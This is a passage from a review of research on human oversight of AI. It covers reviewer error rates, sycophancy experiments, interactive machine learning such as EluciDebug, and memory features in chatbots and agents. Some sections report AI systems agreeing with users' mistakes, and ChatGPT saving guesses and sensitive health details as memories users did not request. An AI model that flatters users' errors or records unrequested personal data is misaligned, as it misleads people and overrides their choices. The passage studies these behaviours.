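The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that displayed the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low, and it did no better than explanations alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a fact-checking study in which raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

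Highlighting what to check worked better. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put a one-line red warning beside the apartments with unusual combinations of rooms. People's estimates then moved further from the model's bad predictions, and those who saw the model's formula no longer did worse than those who didn't. Such a warning is quick to read, but someone has to know which cases need it. The researchers knew because they had invented those apartments.

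With language models, it is harder to know where to direct users' attention. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) confirm that a model tends to fail on sizeable groups of questions that users could learn to recognise. They conclude that teaching people these patterns could work, but that this depends on better automatic methods for finding them.

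An interface might instead monitor the user's behavior and interrupt only when they seem to be skimming. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and tracked how much of it reached participants' finished work. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), there were 77 participants, and those who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to paste whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading. Such signals can mislead, though. In the coding study, the people who fixed a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, which a crude monitor could wrongly flag as inattention.

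### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also overturn correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches and repairs 60% of the errors, but also overturns 4% of the correct outputs.

| | Outputs | What the reviewer does | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 50 | Catches and repairs 30 | 20 |
| Correct at the start | 950 | Wrongly overturns 38 | 38 |
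| Total | 1,000 | Changes 68 | 58 |

Errors rise from 50 to 58, even though the reviewer catches most of the mistakes and is right about 96% of the correct outputs. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of errors caught and f the share of correct outputs overturned, review reduces the number of errors only when

$$p\,d > (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{f}{d+f}$$

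For this reviewer the threshold is 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%. With 200 wrong outputs instead of 50, the same person would cut the errors to 112. So a review step that was worthwhile with an older model can become harmful when a better one replaces it, without the reviewer getting any worse. (The count treats all errors as equal. If a missed error could injure a patient and a needless change only wastes a minute, 58 errors may be better than 50.)

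People probably catch fewer than 60% of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were less common. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the target cases when these made up 10% of the total. Pooling more judgements did not help in that experiment, because a majority vote fails when most voters miss the same case. Someone approving an agent's actions one after another may also miss a larger share of the bad ones when they are rare.

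### When the person is wrong and the assistant gives way

Sometimes the user makes the mistake and the assistant should object. A sycophantic assistant agrees instead, and training on user ratings can encourage this. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 novices debugged machine-learning models with two chatbots, one built to go along with their misconceptions and one built to correct them. The novices performed significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, and 71% noticed no difference between the two.

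That chatbot was designed to be sycophantic. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) looked for sycophancy in ordinary conversations with GPT-4o, an older model. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with the assistant and then submitted final versions. The assistant's advice contained more errors when the person's first ranking had more errors. Final rankings were also worse when the assistant repeated more of the person's errors.

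Some of this may be coincidence, because GPT-4o might have chosen some of the same wrong items without seeing the person's list. The experiment did not test how it ranked the items without that list.

Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy. Then 28 people received general advice on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. This training had no detectable effect on the general carry-over of errors, which is the share of a person's wrong items that appeared anywhere in the assistant's advice (p = 0.712).

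A stricter measure counted only wrong items that the assistant repeated at the same position in the ranking. In the trained group, the odds of such a repeat fell to about a quarter of what would be expected from the control group's change (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73, p = 0.010). The assistant copied people's orderings less but still repeated their wrong items, and the training did not measurably improve the final rankings. On a related measure, person and assistant agreed more closely in the trained group at the start, so part of the drop may be a return to normal.

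Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a model may repeat what is already in the conversation even if it has no tendency to please the user. Writing down a first judgement may protect people from the model's errors, but if they paste that judgement into the chat, the model may repeat any mistakes in it. Keeping the judgement out of the conversation until the model has given its own answer would be safer, although none of these experiments tested that.

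### What combining their strengths requires

The case for combining people and AI is that they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of human raters reached 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

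Help from the AI raised it further, to 91.3%, but only when raters saw the search results and quotations that the AI had collected, without its reasoning or verdict. On the low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly, this evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On those it had judged wrongly, accuracy did not drop (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). Raters with this help took about four minutes per rating (14.8 an hour), and the 91.3% figure relied on several ratings per sentence.

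The same kind of routing would let the hypothetical reviewer reduce the number of errors. Suppose the reviewer reads only the 200 least confident outputs, a fifth of the total, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The reviewer catches 18 of those errors and wrongly overturns about 7 correct outputs, so the number of errors falls from 50 to about 39.

This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to where people do better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar scheme with GPT-5-mini on questions from eight datasets. They gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, too small a difference for the study to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, which limits what even perfect routing could add. On the three datasets about deception, the AI's confidence did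 not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The raters were members of the public, and experts might have helped more.

Showing these raters the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

Another option is to divide the work, which the 2026 meta-analysis associates with better results, though it reports this finding as exploratory. The subtasks still have to cover the original question. When Xu and colleagues had an AI split each item into subtasks, it broke one suspicious conversation into questions about gardening advice, so nobody had to decide whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively.

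The best way for people and AI to work together can also change as people improve. In a later round with the same pool of raters, Jain and colleagues found that unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse on these sentences than raters who worked alone.

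## Correcting a learned model through its own explanation

Preventing a system from repeating a mistake requires changing what it has learned, not just correcting one output. Since the early 2000s, HCI researchers have studied how ordinary users can do this, mostly with classifiers, which are programs that sort items such as emails or photographs into categories. Classifiers are much simpler than language models, so researchers can trace a correction from the user's click to the changed prediction.

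*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits Fails and Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to HCI in 2003. Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons, learned to separate an object such as a hand from its background. The user brushed over a few pixels of each, the system classified the rest of the image, and the user added brushstrokes where the classification was wrong. Amershi and colleagues define interactive machine learning as a process in which each user input immediately changes one aspect of the model by a small amount.

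Crayons accepted only labels (this pixel is hand, that one is background), which give the right answer without the reason for it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants email from her colleague Bob to go in her "sports" folder when it mentions hockey. If she files one such message there, the system might learn that messages about hockey belong in the folder, or that messages from Bob do. More labelled messages would resolve the ambiguity, but the hockey season may be over before Alice receives enough of them.

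People volunteer reasons when an interface lets them. In a study described by Amershi and colleagues, Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited free-form corrections. Participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, including suggestions about which words the classifier should use and how much each should count.

### Explaining a correction back to the system

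In Kulesza and colleagues' approach, called explanatory debugging, the system shows the reasons for a prediction and the user corrects them. For example, a user could look at the words that count towards a prediction of "sports", add "hockey" and remove "Bob".

A model's explanations should be sound (true to the system) and complete (leaving out nothing that matters), but they should not overwhelm people. These demands conflict. Showing ten words from a model that uses 10,000 is incomplete, and explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree is unsound because the explanation describes a different model. One solution is to choose a model simple enough to explain in full. Amershi and colleagues describe an earlier system that let people adjust any of thousands of words. Most users made their classifiers more accurate, but they struggled to choose which words to change and to understand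 why changing one word altered the predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

Corrections should follow four principles. People should be able to act on the explanation directly, by changing how much a word counts in the same chart that shows it. They should be able to undo any change. The system should always honour their feedback, since a study of learning thermostats found that people stop giving feedback when it seems to have no effect. And the display should show what each correction changed, even when the change is small.

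Some experimental evidence supports offering undo. Amershi and colleagues report that people training an image classifier produced better models in the same amount of time when they could undo steps and return to earlier versions.

### The arithmetic behind EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues built these principles into EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program with folders. Its classifier uses a method called multinomial naive Bayes, which scores each folder c for a message d:

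$$\Pr(c \mid d) \propto \Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

Pr(c) is the folder's share of the messages already filed, Pr(wₙ|c) is the probability of word n in that folder, and fₙ is the number of times that word occurs in the new message. The message goes to the folder with the higher score.

A full explanation therefore needs only folder sizes and word probabilities. EluciDebug shows the sizes in a bar graph and the words in a cloud, where a word's colour shows which folder it favours and its size shows how strongly. Another chart lists every word in the model with a bar for each folder, and users can drag the bars up or down. The model starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders, so that everything fits on the chart.

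Dragging a bar changes p in the formula for a word's probability:

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p + F}{\sum p + \sum F}$$

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages, and p is the number of imaginary occurrences added to that count. The sums run over all the words in the model. Programmers usually set p to 1 so that a word missing from a folder does not get a probability of zero, which would make the whole product zero. EluciDebug lets the user raise p.

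Suppose the model uses 10 words, which occur a total of 40 times in the hockey folder, and 2 of those occurrences are "playoff". With p = 1 for every word, the probability of "playoff" is (1 + 2)/(10 + 40) = 0.06. If the user raises p for "playoff" to 7, the sum of the p values becomes 16 and the probability rises to 9/56 = 0.161.

If the baseball folder also gives "playoff" a probability of 0.06, the word favoured neither topic before the correction, and each occurrence now multiplies the odds in favour of hockey by about 2.7. With folders of equal size, a message that contains "playoff" once and none of the other nine words goes from a 50% to a 73% probability of being about hockey. The other nine words become slightly less probable in the hockey folder because the denominator has grown, so the correction can also change the prediction for a message that does not contain "playoff".

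The correction loses almost all its effect as the folder fills up, even though nobody withdrew it. Once F = 20 and ΣF = 400, the same p gives a probability of 27/416 = 0.065, compared with 21/410 = 0.051 if the user had never touched the bar. EluciDebug prevents this by holding the ratios p/F and Σp/ΣF constant. It rescales p to 70 and Σp to 160, which restores the probability to 90/560 = 0.161.

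Rescaling has a cost, which shows up when the formula is rearranged:

$$\frac{p+F}{\sum p+\sum F} = \frac{1+p/F}{1+\sum p/\sum F}\cdot\frac{F}{\sum F} = \frac{4.5}{1.4}\cdot\frac{F}{\sum F} \approx 3.2\,\frac{F}{\sum F}$$

The classifier will treat "playoff" as 3.2 times as common in the folder as it has actually been, however many messages arrive. This suits a user who was right about the word, but if the user was wrong, the error stays until they undo it, whereas the fading version would gradually have corrected it. A system that always applies feedback in full therefore depends heavily on people noticing their own mistakes and using the undo button.

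### Seventy-seven people sort hockey from baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The folders started with five messages about hockey and five about baseball, with another 1,185 messages unsorted. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

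The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of messages put in a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier puts there).

| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words in use during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
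| F1 recalculated with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug users added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the bars 18.3 times. Each action improved their classifiers about twice as much as an action by the other group did.

The result reversed when the researchers recalculated it using every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group had labelled almost four times as many messages, but its classifier could use only ten words from them during the session. Removing that limit let the classifier benefit from the extra labels. The labels-only group never did better for the same number of actions, so the reversal came from the amount of labelling. The word controls may have discouraged labelling, since three EluciDebug users labelled nothing, while everyone in the labels-only group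 labelled at least 56 messages.

The recalculation also ignored every correction people had made to the words, yet the EluciDebug group's classifiers scored slightly higher in the recalculation (0.87) than with the corrections (0.85). Part of the benefit of correcting words may therefore have come from working around the ten-word limit, which was meant to keep the model explainable. The approach is most useful to someone in Alice's situation, who has only a handful of messages and no time to collect more.

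The 52% advantage in understanding also needs a caveat, because EluciDebug's users had a word chart like the one in the program during the test and the others did not. The test asked why the classifier would assign each of 12 short messages to a topic. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which EluciDebug's users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. This shows that people could read the chart, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence that they had formed a better mental model. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size, which the chart did not display (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8).

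### Corrections that did harm

Other researchers have found that people can make a system worse by correcting it. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested YourNews, a news site that built a profile of each person's interests from the articles they had read. It extracted the 100 most heavily weighted words and recommended articles that used similar ones. The profile was open, meaning that people could see it, and they could also add or remove words, which changed the recommendations immediately.

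Ten graduate students collected articles on school security and on food contamination, each using the editable profile for one topic and a hidden profile for the other. With the editable profile, the system recommended fewer relevant articles, and 75% of the articles the students chose were relevant, compared with 87% with the hidden profile. The students rated the editable version slightly higher overall and for control, but these differences were not statistically significant.

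The heaviest editor removed 15 words and added one. On average, only 30% of this person's top 20 recommendations were relevant, compared with 94% and 100% for the two people who changed nothing. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the edits made the recommendations worse, and that removals did more harm than additions. That is plausible, but ten people are too few to establish it, and people who get bad recommendations have more reason to edit.

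Many participants complained that the system kept recommending news they already knew. The profile had no way to express this, and the researchers suspect that people made some of these edits to push such stories down the list. Removing "spinach" would demote the old stories about contaminated spinach, along with any new ones. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky's *NewsMe*, a study of another news system with editable profiles, also advised caution.

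Technical training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. Each person decided whether the model should keep or drop each of 56 words. For each word, the interface showed the model's F1 score on 100 reviews with and without it. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

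The average score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the 2,500. The fall was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the editing made no difference on new reviews, even though the displayed score rose. This is overfitting, in which a model improves on the examples used to tune it but not on new ones. Keeping or dropping a word typically changed the displayed score by 0.04 or 0.05, a difference that a handful of the 100 reviews can produce.

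Participants gave more weight to how positive or negative a word sounded than to its score, but this can also mislead. Qu, Arguello and Wang describe product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. A user who deleted "problems" as an obvious mistake would remove good evidence.

### Does making corrections lower trust?

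Correcting a system might also change how people see it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put errors in 18 photographs. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

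The people who repaired boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember an error better after working to fix it.

The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these factors using data from 107 people, some of it from the earlier study. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who repaired boxes viewed the system's change over time more negatively. The abstract also reports that repairing boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect is statistically significant in the detailed results, which makes the 2020 finding look less secure.

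In two further experiments, participants reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history, and some of them edited the list of words behind each decision, much as in EluciDebug. Editing had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the face-detection results to subjectivity, since people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most but not about whether a box contains a face. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments also differed in their material and the kind of system they used.

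Participants in the textbook experiments thought the system had become more accurate over time, although its accuracy had not changed. A user's impression of improvement is therefore not evidence that a correction worked.

### Why EluciDebug's users succeeded

The most likely explanation is how little training data the classifier had at the start. Someone who follows hockey knows more about its vocabulary than a program can learn from ten messages. The film-review model had 400 training reviews and about 6,460 words and phrases. Wu and colleagues also simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different datasets, algorithms and strategies. Edits tended to help with 500 labelled examples, had no reliable effect with 1,000, and tended to do harm with 5,000. An older study of news profiles, which Ahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that people improved poor profiles but usually damaged good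 ones.

It also matters whether people give the system new information. EluciDebug's users mostly added words that the classifier had not been using, whereas people editing the film-review model could only keep or drop words it already had. When users react to a chart of what the model has learned, they may reinforce a coincidence in the training data. For example, if "Tuesday" occurs by chance in two of the five hockey messages and a user raises its bar because the chart makes it look important, the model counts the evidence from those two messages twice.

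Removing words is not always a mistake, however. EluciDebug's users removed an average of 7.4 of the original ten words and still finished the session with better classifiers than the labels-only group. The original words were selected from ten messages, so many were probably accidental, and removing them did less harm.

Immediate feedback did not prevent harm. YourNews updated its recommendations after every edit, and the film-review interface updated its scores. Ahn and colleagues had expected people to learn from the results of their edits, but concluded that people probably could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring progress on examples that people have not used to choose their edits, and point out that some interactive systems, including EluciDebug, had no separate set of such examples.

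The studies compared here differ in many other ways. A direct test would give the same people the same controls and vary only how much the model had already learned.

### Correcting a neural network's explanation

EluciDebug's word chart shows the numbers that the classifier multiplies, so dragging a bar changes the model itself. A neural network has no single number for a word or an object. *LIMEADE* (2020) distinguishes in this way between transparent models, which already had methods for taking a user's advice about particular inputs, and opaque ones such as deep neural networks. An explanation of an opaque model is usually an approximation, and turning a corrected explanation into different weights takes a further step.

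*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways for users to correct a model through its explanations, an approach often called explanatory interactive learning. For example, a network might recognise horses by a photographer's watermark because most of the horse pictures in its training data have one. A display of influential pixels would highlight the corner containing the watermark, and the user could mark that corner as irrelevant.

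Some methods turn this correction into new training data. They might add copies of the picture in which random pixels replace the watermark, all still labelled "horse", so that the watermark becomes less useful for predicting the label. Other methods add a penalty to the training objective. A simple version is

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_j a_j\, g_j^2$$

The first term is the usual error on the labels. For each pixel j, g measures how much the prediction would change if the pixel changed slightly, and a is 1 if the user marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes the network toward being less sensitive to the marked corner. λ sets the weight of the correction relative to fitting the labels. It is similar to p in EluciDebug, but the user cannot work out in advance how a given value will affect a prediction.

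This kind of feedback can be efficient because, according to Teso and colleagues, a few explanations are often as useful as many labels. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding such counterexamples improved both predictions and explanations, compared with asking people only for labels.

The approach depends on the highlighting being sound, and often it is not. If the network did not use the highlighted corner, the user has corrected the wrong thing. The penalty can also fail, because a network can be insensitive to tiny changes in the watermark's pixels and still respond to the watermark as a whole. Teso and colleagues conclude that no general method yet satisfies all of the principles behind EluciDebug.

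Pixels are also an awkward language for corrections. Someone looking at a misidentified bird is more likely to object that it has webbed feet. Concept interventions allow this. The designer splits the network into two stages, so that it first predicts a set of named concepts from the image and then uses only those concepts to predict the answer:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Here x is the image, ĉ the list of predicted concepts and ŷ the final prediction. Suppose the second stage calculates the probability that a bird is a gull as σ(−2 + 3·webbed + hooked), where σ is the function that turned a total into a probability in TalkTuner's probes. Given an image of a gull standing in long grass, the network predicts 0.2 for webbed feet and 0.6 for a hooked bill. The total is −0.8, so the probability is 31%. The user can see that the feet are webbed and sets that value to 1. The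 total becomes 1.6 and the probability rises to 83%.

This correction applies to only one photograph. The model will make the same error on the next gull in long grass unless a developer retrains the first stage on the corrected value. It also cannot repair the second stage, which might give webbed feet too much weight. Teso and colleagues list other methods for that problem, in which people correct how much the model relied on each concept and training enforces those corrections with a penalty.

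Concept interventions require someone to choose the concepts beforehand, and usually to label training images with them. A concept's name can also be misleading. If the value for webbed feet partly reflects water in the background, setting it to 1 has effects the user did not intend.

### Applying the principles to language models

None of the experiments in this section used a language model, but their principles can be compared with what is known about such models. Undo is easy when the correction is text, such as a written rule that the user can delete. A correction trained into the weights is much harder to undo unless the developer has kept an earlier version of the model. A system can also show the effect of a correction, for example with marked-up drafts like DimSteer's.

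Letting people act on the explanation directly is harder. EluciDebug could use one chart as both explanation and control because both referred to the same numbers. In TalkTuner, the best signals for reading and for steering were different, so a designer can put the display and the control in the same place but may need a separate mechanism for each. Side effects are also likely, because a language model's answer depends on more than the few attributes on a dashboard, whereas a gull's classification depends only on its named concepts.

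A language model's interface can show all of the inputs, but it cannot show the calculation in a form a person could read. The reasons a model gives for its answers do not fill this gap, since they may not be the real ones. A user who replies "don't assume I'm on a tight budget" may get a better answer simply because the sentence is new input, even if the budget had nothing to do with the original answer. The user would then wrongly believe that it did.

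The principle of always honouring feedback changes most. EluciDebug's arithmetic guaranteed that a raised bar would keep its effect as more messages arrived. An instruction to a language model has no guaranteed effect, as the tests with different scaffolds showed. A designer can ensure that the system keeps the instruction and supplies it every time, but can find out whether the model follows it only by testing.

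## Storing corrections as editable memories and written rules

Most language-model products store corrections as text. If a traveller tells a chatbot "don't assume I'm on a tight budget", the software can save a sentence such as "User is not on a tight budget", find it when the traveller plans another trip, and add it to the model's context (the text the model reads before it answers). The model's weights stay the same. People can read, edit and delete these corrections, but a correction changes an answer only if each of these steps works.

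| Step | What can go wrong | What the traveller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | The system saves nothing | Cheap hotels again on the next trip |
| Wording | The system saves "User likes luxury" | Expensive suggestions for a student's birthday present |
| Retrieval | A search of the notes misses this one | Cheap hotels again |
| Use | The model reads the note but does not follow it | Cheap hotels again |
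| Upkeep | The traveller loses their job and the note stays | Hotels they can no longer afford |

The traveller sees the same cheap hotels whether the system didn't save the note, saved it but didn't pass it to the model, or passed it to the model, which didn't follow it. A page that lists saved notes can show whether the system saved this one. Telling the other two failures apart requires a record of what went into the model's context.

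### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT saved. The memories came from data that 80 regular users requested under European data protection law and donated. Of these users, 65 had at least one memory. In the conversations that produced memories, about one in eleven user messages triggered one.

Only 84 of the memories (4%) followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without one, which OpenAI's documentation allows when a detail might be useful later. The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". That search would probably miss requests such as "from now on, use metric units", so the share of unrequested memories may be somewhat lower.

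On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. These ratings are more informative than the paper's headline accuracy figure, which is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. The headline figure is based on the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, so "User loves flying" would count as two-thirds grounded in "User hates flying".

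The history given to GPT-4o included earlier memories, so a mistake copied from an old memory would count as supported. This probably made little difference, since the average rating was 4.25 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation. A larger limitation is that the researchers compared memories with chats but did not ask participants whether the memories were true or welcome.

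Some of the errors would matter in a recommender system. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved that the user wants to improve their energy levels by changing their diet. Both are reasonable guesses, but ChatGPT stored them in the same form as things the users had said.

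OpenAI's policy is for ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. Even so, 7% of the memories contained data in categories that the law specially protects, mostly health, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o did this labelling too, and agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

### Memory pages in current products

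ChatGPT's users can review, update and delete the memories it stores about them. Google began rolling out a page with similar controls for its Gemini chatbot in November 2026. As Keverenge reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026), the page sorts what Gemini remembers by the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or remove details and see a history of changes. Google says the page is limited to adults in the US with a paid plan, though Keverenge also found it in a browser on a free account outside the country.

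Anthropic's Claude has comparable controls. *How To Edit Claude's Memory* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that users can edit or delete items and choose whether the memory includes sensitive topics. For developers building their own agents, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a system that stores memories as files and logs which agent and session each came from. Developers can make an organisation's shared memory read-only while keeping each user's own memory editable.

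A log of origins would help with the Nirvana entry, because the user could see the request that led to it. A change history helps when an entry was correct until someone, or the system, rewrote it.

Deleting an entry may not make a chatbot forget it. Gemini can also recall details from past conversations, so a user who removes a detail from the summary needs to know whether Gemini can still find it in the original chat. Keverenge confirmed that the page displayed remembered details and offered controls for them, but did not report whether an edit changed later answers.

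The students who edited their YourNews profiles made their recommendations worse, and people who edit a memory page could make similar mistakes. Memory entries are readable statements, so they are easier to understand than YourNews's weighted words. But the user still has to guess which entry caused a bad answer, and may delete a harmless one.

### Notes the model does not read or follow

An agent that writes its own notes has to choose what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) studies this problem. In one experiment, Claude models answered a series of questions about a database, each in a new session. After each question, the model received the right answer and could write a note. Only the notes carried over between sessions.

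Notes can help a great deal in this setting. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) gives average scores for Claude Opus 5.5 of 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, the older Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without being told. Prompting Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses about past errors nearly doubled its score, but the prompt changed both things at once, so the gain can't be credited to reading the notes alone.

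A designer can avoid the problem by loading important notes into every session. This takes up space in the context and carries any wrong note into every session. The model also may not follow a note that has been loaded. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model follows instruction files less well as they get longer. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its automatic memory, which serve as an index to the rest.

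Instructions about what to save can also hurt performance. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of having notes. In a test with legal documents, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. Briefs based on that table covered 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage rose after each contract had its own page, written by one agent that quoted the terms word for word.

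*The components of agent memory* also compares two models playing the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one badge, while Fable 5 had nine files and four badges. Fable 5 is a far stronger model and might have earned more badges with any filing system, so this comparison is limited evidence about how to keep notes. How Sonnet 3.7 used its notes over time is better evidence. It recorded details of a game that kept changing, and spent more and more of its time looking through them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making a move in the game.

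Even a model that finds the right note can misapply it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for how memories distort an agent's answers, includes a case in which the agent turned one person's working style into advice for a whole group. In other cases, an outdated memory still influenced the answer although the agent had recognised the newer one. *MemSyco-Bench* concludes that many memory failures happen after retrieval, when the model decides poorly how to use the note; better search would not fix these failures.

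### When an old note is worse than none

A survey of 435 papers, quoted in Bronsdon's *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026), found that researchers have paid more attention to saving memories than to retiring them. Yet an agent with outdated memories can do worse than one with no memory.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a simple condition for this. Suppose the system shows the model an outdated note with probability ξ, and the model follows it with probability η. The note then causes errors at a rate of at least ξη. If b is the benefit of the memories that are still valid, memory does net harm when

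$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

For example, if an outdated note about the traveller's budget is included in 60% of requests and the model follows it in half of them, it causes errors in 30% of the answers. The other memories would have to prevent at least that many errors to compensate.

TEPA, the system they built, gives every memory a key (what it is about) and a value (what it asserts). "Tight" and "comfortable" would be conflicting values under the key "travel budget". For each memory the system counts s observations that support it and f that contradict it, and estimates how likely it is to be valid:

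$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA stops using a memory when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when recent observations mostly contradict it. It moves the memory to an archive, which people can still consult but ordinary retrieval cannot reach.

The researchers simulated tasks in which the right way to use a tool changed without notice. When the old lessons were completely wrong, an agent that kept every memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory and 95.0% for TEPA. They got almost the same results in a version that ran real files.

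These numbers show how much harm an old note can do under controlled conditions, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots. Fixed programs, not language models, made the decisions in these simulations, and the researchers supplied the keys. A chatbot would have to infer on its own that "we've just had twins" might be relevant to an entry about travel budgets.

TEPA would also be too slow to accept some corrections. After eight supporting observations, q is 9/10, and one contradiction lowers it only to 9/11, or 0.82. With the default settings, a new value also needs three supporting observations before it can replace the old one. Slow revision makes sense for lessons an agent draws from its own successes, but a person who mentions once that they have become vegetarian should not have to provide two more observations before the system updates its memory.

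For a direct statement like that, simply replacing the old value may be enough. A rule that kept only the latest value also scored 21.0% in the simulation, where it could learn a new value only by first succeeding with it. But it did as well as TEPA on a separate test that supplied the updated facts directly.

### Deleting, overwriting and marking as withdrawn

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting facts that people tend to revise, such as addresses and schedules. When a system added the new value without removing the old one, a search often returned both, and the agent averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. The entries had no dates or sources to show which value was current.

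The drawback of overwriting is that a wrong entry can replace a correct one. *MoM* (2026) points out that the correct entry then can't be recovered from memory. This will happen because the language model that writes the entries makes mistakes.

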